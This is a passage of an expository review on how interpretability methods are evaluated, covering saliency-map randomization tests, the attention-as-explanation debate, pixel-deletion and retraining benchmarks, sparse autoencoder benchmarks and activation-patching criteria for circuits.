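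For photographs, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the labeled pictures in ImageNet, and randomized its weights in 17 stages. It also used two smaller networks, one convolutional (it slides small filters across the image) and one fully connected. Each was trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

The second test randomizes the data. The researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might be labeled 2, and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorizing the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared the maps for this network with those for a network trained on the true labels. If a method produces the same maps for both, those maps cannot be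 explaining the relationship between the images and their true labels.

Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are, and the paper uses four:

- Signed rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, from most negative to most positive.
- Unsigned rank correlation does the same after dropping minus signs, so a pixel that counts strongly against the label ranks as high as one that counts strongly for it.
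- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps for brightness, contrast and pattern.
- The last measure correlates summaries of the directions of edges in each map.

As a calibration, the researchers compared real saliency maps with random noise on 50 images, and all four measures came out close to zero.

### Which methods passed

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM weights the output of each filter in the last convolutional layer by that filter's effect on the class score, then adds the weighted outputs into a coarse heat map.

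Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but replaces negative values with zero whenever the backward calculation reaches a ReLU unit. The resulting maps are crisp, whereas plain gradients often look like static. But on every network and dataset, the maps did not change however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomized. For a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, the map was almost indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, failed as well.

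Integrated Gradients had mixed results. After several stages of randomization, a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph, and the unsigned rank correlation stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird remained visible after the signs of the attributions were scrambled because the method's formula includes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a black baseline, this factor is the image itself, and multiplying an image by random numbers produces a speckled version of the same image.

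Two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients had already objected to an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which reported only unsigned results. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) points out that nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. A black baseline gives all those pixels an attribution of zero, and two maps that share so many zeros are bound to correlate. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation dropped from nearly 1 to about 0.4. They got the same correlation when they multiplied a digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers. When they restored the signs, it dropped to zero.

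This reply shows that the attributions do depend on the weights, but it does not justify the usual way of displaying them. Sundararajan and Taly concede that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers, and someone who sees only an unsigned heat map could still mistake a randomized network's map for a trained network's.

### Why some maps resemble edge detection

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed methods with an edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector involves no training and no network, so it cannot explain a network's prediction. Yet its output closely resembles a Guided Backpropagation map and highlights the parts of an animal that a person would expect a classifier to use. A viewer may therefore mistake a bird's outline for the network's reason for classifying the image as a bird.

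The paper also shows how a network with random weights can pick out edges. Its example is a network that slides a single 3×3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. In a uniform region, neighboring pixels have the same pattern of active positions and therefore the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the gradient map.

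Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had already explained why Guided Backpropagation's output depends so little on the network. In a layer with many random filters, the filters that respond to an image patch resemble it slightly more than they would by chance, so adding them up produces a copy of the patch. A plain gradient adds some of these filters with positive weights and others with negative weights, which cancels the copy and leaves noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the copy remains.

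Nie and colleagues prove that in a simple random network with enough filters, the method approximately recovers the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. About a thousand filters are enough when each covers 3×3 pixels in three colors. The mathematics is less clear-cut for trained networks, but when they gave one a photograph of a tabby cat, the map for its top answer was almost the same as the maps for randomly chosen classes.

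Other methods that alter the backward calculation have a related problem. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that several of them, including common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), ignore the later layers. Many of these methods pass back only positive contributions, which amounts to multiplying at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices turns almost any starting vector toward the same direction, so the final layers, which decide between classes, can do little more than rescale the map. One version of LRP gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel." Of the methods they tested that alter the backward calculation, only DeepLIFT avoided this problem, because it lets positive and negative contributions mix.

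These derivations considerably strengthen the case against Guided Backpropagation. They trace the failure to the method's own rules, so a badly chosen similarity measure cannot be the only cause.

### What a failure rules out

A method is invariant to randomization if it gives the same explanation for an input whether the model is the original or a randomized version. Adebayo and colleagues reject a method only when this invariance conflicts with the task. Debugging depends on what the model learned, so an invariant method is no use for it. The invariance is harmless for a task that does not require distinguishing the two models. Adebayo and colleagues allow, for instance, that a method insensitive to the weights might still reveal something about the network's architecture.

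A method must pass a randomization test to be suitable for tasks that need sensitivity, but passing is never enough. A program that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass, because it would draw a different map for every network, but it would explain nothing. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise presents the test as a condition that even the most naive method should meet.

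A randomized network is used here as a null model, a system without the property under study. Neuroscientists used the same logic when they scanned a dead salmon to see whether their statistical analysis would show brain activity. Safety researchers later applied it to sparse autoencoders trained on random networks.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, proposed a test in which the saliency map should stay the same. They trained a network on digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a copy for digits with values from −1 to 0, adjusting only the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks give the same prediction for every digit, so the researchers argued that their maps should match too. Gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was the darkest value in the data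 but failed when it was a vector of zeros. When the shift was checkerboard-shaped, Integrated Gradients failed with both baselines, and the checkerboard appeared in the map.

This test is less damaging to Integrated Gradients than it looks. A vector of zeros is a black image for the original network and a white one for its copy, so the method was comparing the digit with two different images. The user has to choose a baseline that represents the same image for both networks.

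### How the choice of images affects the verdict

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results of the 2018 experiments reflect a property of the images, not of the methods. Highlighting the digit in an MNIST image is right for a trained network, and it may also be right for a random one, because the image contains nothing else to respond to. ImageNet photographs, which often show a single centered object, could produce the same effect.

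They put the objection in causal terms. The task determines both what the trained model learns and which images people test it on, so it can distort a comparison between trained and random models. Their version of the test averages over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a model trained on task t, M′ is a random model, and the last term is the probability that image x came from task t. The 2018 test is the special case with only the standard task.

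Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which they knew what a correct map should highlight. In one, they joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular group, here the espresso. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the espresso for this network, but highlighted the two pictures alike for a random one. In another task, they added shapes to MNIST digits, and both methods highlighted whichever the network had learned to name, the shape or the digit.

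| Method | Shifted inputs, Kindermans and colleagues | Random weights, Adebayo and colleagues | Designed tasks, Yona and Greenfeld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Depends on baseline | Split | Not tested |

Results on the designed tasks refute the broad claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model, but they do not show that it responds to the parts of the model that matter most. A trained network differs from a random one in every layer, so a method can pass by responding to the early layers alone. Sixt and colleagues found that randomizing only the last layer left Guided Backpropagation's map identical. For an ordinary photograph of one object, the map might also have looked the same without any training. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that a carefully run sanity check may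 be too weak to separate the existing methods.

### Noise, surviving layers and attempted repairs

Using the test to rank methods by how much their maps change creates a further problem. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that unrelated noise gets close to the best possible score on SSIM. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are statistically much like noise, so some of their good score may come from noisiness rather than sensitivity to the weights, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

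The cascade also starts at the top, so the lower layers stay intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't use it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to remain important, because random weights seldom let weak ones outweigh them. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. In one such network, Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer and found that the class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones. A correct explanation should hardly change in that case, but the ranking scores explanations lower when they stay the same.

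A conflict between two tests led the researchers to these problems. Guided Backpropagation and LRP did poorly under randomization but clearly beat gradients and Integrated Gradients when the researchers covered the highest-ranked patches with blurred copies and measured how far the network's score fell. Several members of the team had helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, though that doesn't affect the proofs. The covering test is weak evidence by itself. It uses altered images, as the researchers acknowledge, and covering an object's outline may lower most classifiers' scores, so an edge detector might also do well.

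Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomization test should be used only to check whether the weights affect an explanation at all. Much of the 2018 result holds under that restriction. Adebayo's team also randomized entire networks, and Guided Backpropagation's maps still looked the same, which lower layers with intact weights cannot explain.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test instead. One change averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before the comparison, so that a method gains less from producing noisy maps. This reduced the largest gap between methods only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

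The other repair randomizes the whole network and asks whether the map has become more disordered:

q = [ξ(ê) − ξ(e)] / ξ(e)

Here e is the trained network's map, ê is the random network's map, and ξ is the entropy of the attribution values, which is high when they are spread evenly over many levels. A positive q means that the random network's map is more disordered. This measure ranks Guided Backpropagation above plain gradients, reversing the original order. But it assumes that a random network should have a more disordered map, and it did not always rank a map made of random numbers last.

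Hedström and colleagues also scored the original test and both repairs for reliability. A reliable test's results should hold under minor disturbances and change under serious ones. All three scored between about 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every attribution method they tried changed at least a little under randomization, and they count all of them as passing the yes-or-no version, whereas Adebayo's team had judged Guided Backpropagation unchanged. A yes-or-no test still needs a threshold for how much change is enough, and neither group derives one from what a user needs to see.

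A designer can also add a step that makes a method pass the randomization tests. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) start from the gradient multiplied by the input, which, like Integrated Gradients, produces maps that still resemble the input image after the model's weights are randomized. They compute a map for every label and compare the scores at each pixel. In each label's map, they keep a positive score only if no other label gives that pixel a higher one, and a negative score only if no other label gives it a lower one. They set all other pixels to zero.

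In a random network, every label is about equally likely to win a given pixel. With ImageNet's thousand classes, the chosen label wins only a pixel or two in every thousand, so the map goes nearly blank and the method passes the randomization test. Gupta and Arora have a sensible reason for the competition, since a pixel that supports "dog" more than "cat" is poor evidence for "cat." But the pixels that remain keep exactly the scores they had before. The method passes largely because of the arithmetic of the competition, so passing doesn't show that those scores are accurate.

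### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers working on language had a similar argument a year later. Many language models of the time turned each word of a text into a list of numbers and then took a weighted average of the lists, using attention weights that the model computed for each text. Because a word with a large weight contributes more to the average, people displayed the weights as a heat map over the words and read it as an explanation.

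Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading in two ways. First, they compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, and found little agreement. Second, they held the rest of the model fixed and changed the attention weights. They shuffled the weights, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged, and found some. They argued that if a very different heat map goes with the same prediction, it is hard to claim that the original one explains it. Adebayo's team had instead changed the model and checked whether the explanation changed.

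Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the substitute weights did not belong to any trained model. A model's parameters produce its attention weights and its reading of the words together, and Jain and Wallace had cut the two apart. The reply therefore trained complete new models to make the same predictions with different attention. It also added controls that the original test had lacked:

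- Some models gave every word equal weight. If such a model does just as well, the task does not need attention and cannot be used to judge it.
- Others differed only in their random seed, to show how much attention varies by chance.
- A simpler network, which read each word separately, received attention weights from the other models. The deliberately different weights served it less well than the original ones.

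Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier work had not disproved that attention weights can serve as explanations. As the double negative in their title suggests, this is a weaker claim than that the weights are faithful.

The disagreement is about whether an explanation has to be the only one possible. Two judges can reach the same verdict for different reasons, and each judge's reasons still explain that judge's decision. Similarly, if a second model makes the same prediction with different attention weights, that does not show that the first model's weights are misleading. It does count against the claim that the prediction could only have come from attending to certain words. The comparison with gradients has a separate weakness, because it treats another disputed method as the reference.

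Later results varied with the model and the task. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) found only modest agreement between attention and gradients in a network that reads words in context, and stronger agreement in a simpler network. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training models to have deliberately different attention worked for text classification but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) urges great care in drawing conclusions from attention, but still recommends using the weights to spot a model that focuses on the wrong part of its input.

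### What became of the methods that failed

The randomization test became popular. A 2024 review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, includes it among the ways to evaluate a method, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to networks that locate objects in a scene. Researchers who propose new methods often report passing the test as evidence for them, as in *SUNY* (2023). Some draw too strong a conclusion from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) infers from a large change in its explanations under randomization that the regions they highlight are what the model really sees, although noise would have changed just as much. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method it compared passed, so the test could not help choose among them.

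Methods that failed the tests remained in use. Sixt and colleagues describe methods that alter the backward calculation as popular with practitioners, and mention studies that used saliency maps to classify whale sounds and LRP to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Those studies date from about a year after the 2018 paper, too soon to show much about its influence. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) is better evidence because it reports a recent proliferation of such methods seven years later. It links people's trust in them to their clear pictures and their success at exposing models that rely on irrelevant cues. It also offers a new defense of them, arguing that they show which information in the input the model used rather than scoring each pixel. Meanwhile, Sarpong and Commey still used Guided Backpropagation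 in 2026 as their example of a method that fails sanity checks.

The papers show that the test changed what researchers report about new methods, but not how many practitioners gave up an older method because of it. No known figures compare how many people used Guided Backpropagation before and after 2018.

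## Benchmarks as a way to rank methods

A randomization test can rule out a method, but it doesn't rank the methods that pass. To rank them, researchers use benchmarks, which score every method on the same task. The score depends on someone's judgment about what a good explanation does, expressed as a formula.

Which method ranks higher can depend on the benchmark's formula. Suppose a model computes 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂ and the input is (1, 10). The gradient is (0.7, 0.3), which ranks x₁ first. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives (0.7, 3), which ranks x₂ first. One common benchmark for linear models treats the weights as the correct answer, so the gradient scores higher. Another sets the top-ranked feature to zero and measures how far the output falls. It falls by 0.7 without x₁ and by 3 without x₂, so Integrated Gradients scores higher. More data would not settle whether an explanation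 should show how fast the output changes with each feature, which the first benchmark rewards, or how much each feature contributed, which the second rewards.

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object both to benchmarks that compare explanations with the model's weights and to those that change the input. Using the weights makes the same explanation correct for every input. Many such benchmarks also compare only the order or signs of the features, so an explanation gets the same score whether the weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98. Benchmarks that change the input depend on how the model handles artificial data. Rawal, Fu and colleagues instead score an explanation by how well its top-ranked features predict the model's output on real data. This avoids the problems with both kinds of benchmark, but a feature that the model ignores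 can also predict the output if it is correlated with one that the model uses.

Sarpong and Commey note that one faithfulness metric often ranks a method highest when another ranks it lowest. They recommend reporting several metrics and where they disagree. This is honest, but users still have to work out which metric fits their question.

### Deleting pixels

An early benchmark for heat maps came from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They divided each photograph into patches of 9×9 pixels and filled the patches with random colors one at a time, starting with the patch that the map ranked highest. After each step, they recorded the network's score for its original answer. A method's result is the average drop over L steps:

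AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ], averaged over all images

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original photograph and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the same photograph after k patches have been changed. With 100 patches changed, about 16% of each image, LRP produced larger drops than gradients or deconvolution, an older method, on all three datasets.

Samek and colleagues, some of whom had helped invent LRP, insisted that the test did not favor it. But they openly assume that a region is relevant if replacing its contents in arbitrary ways lowers the score. A gradient instead shows which changes would make the image more or less like a car, which they acknowledge is a different problem. The gradient therefore ranked last partly because of how they chose to define relevance.

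The larger flaw, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised, is that the altered images are unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. A new network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information, and the first network had failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

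The value that replaces the deleted pixels also affects the ranking. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which changing this value changed the order of six methods. And once researchers accept a score as the definition of faithfulness, they can design methods to maximize it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) directly optimizes both the deletion score and the insertion score, which is measured by restoring the top-ranked pixels to a blank image. If a method optimized this way ranks first, that shows it is good at deletion and insertion, and any further conclusion depends on trusting the two scores.

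### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a benchmark called ROAR (remove and retrain) to deal with unfamiliar images:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the method.

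"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" removes the features that a method ranks as most important, retrains the model and measures how far accuracy falls. The paper first tests this procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carry information. When the features were ranked in exactly the wrong order and removed without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so a worthless ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy held until the 12 useless features had been removed.

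They then ran ROAR on three large image datasets, training five networks for each setting. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking of the pixels, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image, did not help. But SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, easily beat the random ranking.

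*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) observed that Integrated Gradients satisfies the completeness and sensitivity axioms yet does poorly on ROAR, and concluded that the field needed benchmarks.

But a ROAR score may not describe the original model. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, one reviewer pointed out that people use saliency maps to ask how an existing model makes its decisions, whereas ROAR trains many new models. If a network recognizes dogs by a watermark in the corner of the photograph, a faithful map highlights the watermark. ROAR then removes the watermark and trains a new network, which learns to recognize the dog itself, so accuracy barely falls and the faithful map gets a bad score. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise treats ROAR as indicating the key features of a dataset more than those of one model.

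Hooker and colleagues accept that the networks differ, but reply that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information, so the reply supports good scores more than bad ones.

Good scores also turned out to be suspect. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs, neither of which uses a model to choose the pixels. One removes scattered random pixels, and the other removes a random rectangle of the same area.

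| Share of image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scattered pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| Accuracy, one rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

The rectangle gets a far better ROAR score although it contains no information about a model. Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps. Blurring cannot add information about the model because it does not use the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Two NeurIPS reviewers had worried that ROAR might favor coarse maps, and Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects. Those methods may have scored well partly because of the shape of the regions they removed.

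Shape can also make a good map look bad. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, consider a network that reports whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map leads to the object's removal, which leaves a gray hole on that side, and a new network can read the answer from the position of the hole. They separate this effect from the one that the benchmark is meant to measure:

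I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

I stands for mutual information, or how much knowing one thing tells you about another. C is the class, M is the pattern of removed pixels, and x′ is the altered image. The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the benchmark is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the pattern of removed pixels. The third would cancel the second, but it shrinks to zero when the removed pixels are easy to see, such as when they are all filled with one fixed color.

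The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Rong and colleagues trained a network only on the patterns of pixels removed using a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. Patterns of randomly removed pixels contain no information about the class, so the leak may help explain ROAR's best-known result, that popular methods did worse than random. That result therefore does not establish that these methods are useless for finding what a model relies on.

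Rong and colleagues' own benchmark, ROAD, makes removed pixels harder to detect by replacing each with a noisy average of its neighbors. A reliable benchmark should rank methods similarly whether it removes the most important pixels first or the least important. When removed pixels were filled with one fixed color, the two rankings of eight methods had a correlation of about zero. With ROAD's filling, the correlation was about 0.6. ROAD also needs no retraining, which cut computing time by 99%. But it still favored coarse maps. Song and colleagues found that blurring maps improved their ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

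### Planted answers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing methods on cases where the right answer is known, but building that answer into the data is not enough, because the network may not use it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects in the center and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects in the center, so an attribution map that highlighted them would have matched the intended answer but been wrong about the network.

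One benchmark uses a network whose weights were set by hand. The network counts the pixels of certain colors in an image and outputs the most common of those colors, so every pixel in those colors is relevant and the background is not. An attribution method passes if its map overlaps well enough with the relevant pixels. Integrated Gradients fails with the usual black baseline but passes when the baseline is the exact dark gray of the background. Deep SHAP finds the relevant pixels but often gets wrong whether they count for or against the network's answer.

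The failure of Integrated Gradients is evidence against its default baseline, not its formula. The failure still matters in practice, because a real photograph has no single background color from which the user could determine the right baseline.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that fails under these conditions cannot be trusted elsewhere, but that is too strong unless someone has claimed that the method works on every network. They acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and a method could do badly on hand-set weights but well on learned ones. They also designed the network so that every relevant pixel matters equally, in line with the sensitivity and symmetry axioms, so a method based on other axioms might rank lower for that reason. *XAI-Units* (2025) is a collection of similar small tests.

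Researchers can also use a planted answer to test other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by deletion and by insertion and compared each ranking with the true one. The correlations were 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion. When they made the network respond erratically to unfamiliar colors, as trained networks tend to, the correlations dropped to 0.47 and 0.02. Under those conditions, a faithful method would be about as likely as an unfaithful one to get a low insertion score.

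### Known binding sites in DNA

In biology, experiments can sometimes show which part of an input matters, so researchers don't have to plant the answer themselves. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) tested five attribution methods on three models that predict whether a protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. The tests covered five proteins and used more than 88,000 sequences in which experiments had located the binding site.

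The methods gave conflicting results. The average rank correlation between any two was below 0.4, and it was −0.02 between Integrated Gradients and a method called the Categorical Jacobian. No two methods shared as many as half of their 20 most important positions. A survey of 3,575 genomics papers, conducted by a language model, found that 86% used only one method, so their readers would not have seen such conflicts.

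How well the methods recovered the binding sites depended on the protein. For CTCF, which binds a long and distinctive sequence, the regions each method picked out typically overlapped the true site by more than half. For SP1 and TBP, the overlap was close to zero in most sequences for every method.

It is unclear whether the models or the explanation methods failed. SP1 binds in regions rich in the DNA letters G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T. A model could therefore predict binding from the overall mix of letters without finding the site, and a faithful explanation of that model would not highlight the site either. For these two proteins, masking the top-ranked positions barely changed one model's predictions, which could mean that the methods chose the wrong positions or that the evidence was spread over the whole sequence. Running the model on sequences with the same mix of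 letters but no binding site would help distinguish these possibilities. Until someone does that, the low scores show that these explanations are unsafe for locating binding sites, but not that they misdescribe the models.

### Benchmarks for tools used in safety research

Benchmarks for mechanistic interpretability arrived later and borrowed many of the same ideas. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scores sparse autoencoders on eight measures and compares more than 200 of them, mostly with one another. Its tasks include these:

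- Sparse probing: a simple classifier has to recognize an attribute, such as a person's profession, from a handful of SAE features.
- Automated interpretation: one language model labels a feature, and another uses the label to predict when the feature will be active.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR): researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, then delete the SAE features linked to gender and measure how much of the bias goes away.
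- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP): deleting the features for one profession should damage the classifier for that profession and leave the others alone.

The main finding was that SAEs with better scores on the traditional measures, such as how accurately they reconstruct activations, did not reliably do better on the other tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features in nested groups, were slightly worse on the traditional measures but much better at separating concepts.

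*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with simpler tools on two versions of Google's Gemma 2. It tests how well each method detects a given concept in a text and steers the model to write about it. For steering, a language model gives each output three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, and SAEs scored below 0.2. For detection, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, subtracting average activations scored about 0.94 and SAEs about 0.70.

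The detection result is weaker evidence against SAEs than it appears, because much of the shortfall came from the automatically written feature labels. When AxBench used labeled examples to pick the SAE feature instead, the score rose to about 0.92. The same change did not improve steering, so the low steering score is evidence against SAEs, at least when the user already knows which concept to ask for. AxBench does not test whether SAEs can find concepts that nobody thought of, which is one of the main reasons for using them.

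*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models in two tracks. In the first track, methods have to find the circuit responsible for a task, such as arithmetic or working out which of two people received a gift. The best methods either estimate each component's effect from gradients or learn which components they can switch off. This track has two scores because a good circuit can mean one that does the task well or one that behaves like the full model, mistakes included. In the second track, methods have to find where a model stores a particular variable. The best was distributed alignment search, a supervised method that learns the location from examples. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons.

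### How reliable the SAE scores are

A low score counts against a method only if a correct explanation would have scored higher. Chanin (2026), who had helped create SAEBench, tested this directly for SAEs in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by running six of its evaluations five times each on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. Scores varied by about 0.2% for the best version of sparse probing and by 23% for TPP with 50 deleted features. The average score on that TPP evaluation was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 before one run of each would be enough to distinguish them.

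Chanin also scored SAEs repeatedly during training on a real language model. With 500 features deleted, SCR and TPP scores got worse as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

The most direct test used artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on them and built a perfect one by hand from the true features. At its standard setting, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP's standard score barely correlated with how closely an SAE's features matched the true ones. Artificial activations may not resemble real ones, and SCR's results changed a lot between versions of the artificial model. But the decline during training does not depend on artificial activations, and Chanin reasonably advises against using either measure. Both are among SAEBench's tests of how well SAEs separate concepts,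 so the favorable result for Matryoshka SAEs needs support from other measures.

Sparse probing tracked the true quality of the SAEs, but its scores saturated on the simplest tasks, where almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 although their similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing is also less reliable for comparing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three random seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures reliably separated the variants. On several others, the best-scoring variant changed with each seed.

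This is a problem for researchers who improve SAEs by comparing small changes, because a benchmark that can separate very different designs may still rank similar ones by chance. It explains less of why SAEs do worse than other tools. The gap in steering on AxBench is far too wide to come from a random seed, and Google DeepMind's negative results on a safety-related task also suggest that the weakness is real.

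### Explanations and placebos

None of these benchmarks measures whether an explanation helps anybody. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) distinguishes correctness, which is a property of the explanation, from understanding, which is a state of the user.

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) ran a large experiment to test whether feature attributions help human decision-makers. They complained that researchers often treat a method's interpretability as an axiom and never check it. As a control, they used placebo explanations, which don't convey the model's reasons. The control matters because people may trust a prediction more, or think about it longer, when it comes with any explanation. Comparing real explanations only with no explanation would confuse that effect with the effect of their content.

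Feature attributions were only marginally useful, and in some cases they led people to worse decisions. This result comes from one decision task, and the same attributions might be more useful to an engineer looking for a bug. It is a reason to test attributions with their intended users before relying on them as a decision aid. It is not evidence that the attributions were unfaithful, since people can misread or ignore an accurate explanation.

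## Formal standards for claims about a model's mechanisms

Benchmarks compare methods, but mechanistic researchers usually have to defend a claim about one network, for example that certain attention heads find the repeated name in a sentence. Attribution axioms do little to support such claims, because a method that satisfies implementation invariance cannot show how a network reaches its answer. These researchers, many of them in AI safety, therefore proposed tests that change something inside the network and compare the result with what the claim predicts.

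### Activation patching and circuits

Most of these tests use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris." A researcher runs the model on that sentence and saves the output of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in," replacing that component's output with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome," the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

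A claim about a circuit covers many components at once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Most of the team worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In this task, called indirect object identification, if Mary and John go to a store and John gives away a bottle of milk, the model should name Mary as the recipient. The team's proposed circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. One class passes on a signal about the repeated name's position, and another uses that signal to copy the other name to the end of the sentence.

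They judged the circuit by three criteria. F measures performance, such as how much more likely the model is to output "Mary" than "John." M is the full model, C is the circuit, and C \ K is the circuit without the components in K.

- Faithfulness: the circuit performs about as well on its own as the full model, so F(C) ≈ F(M). This is narrower than the usual sense of the word, because it compares only performance.
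- Completeness: the circuit leaves out nothing that the model uses for the task. For every set K of the circuit's components, F(C \ K) ≈ F(M \ K).
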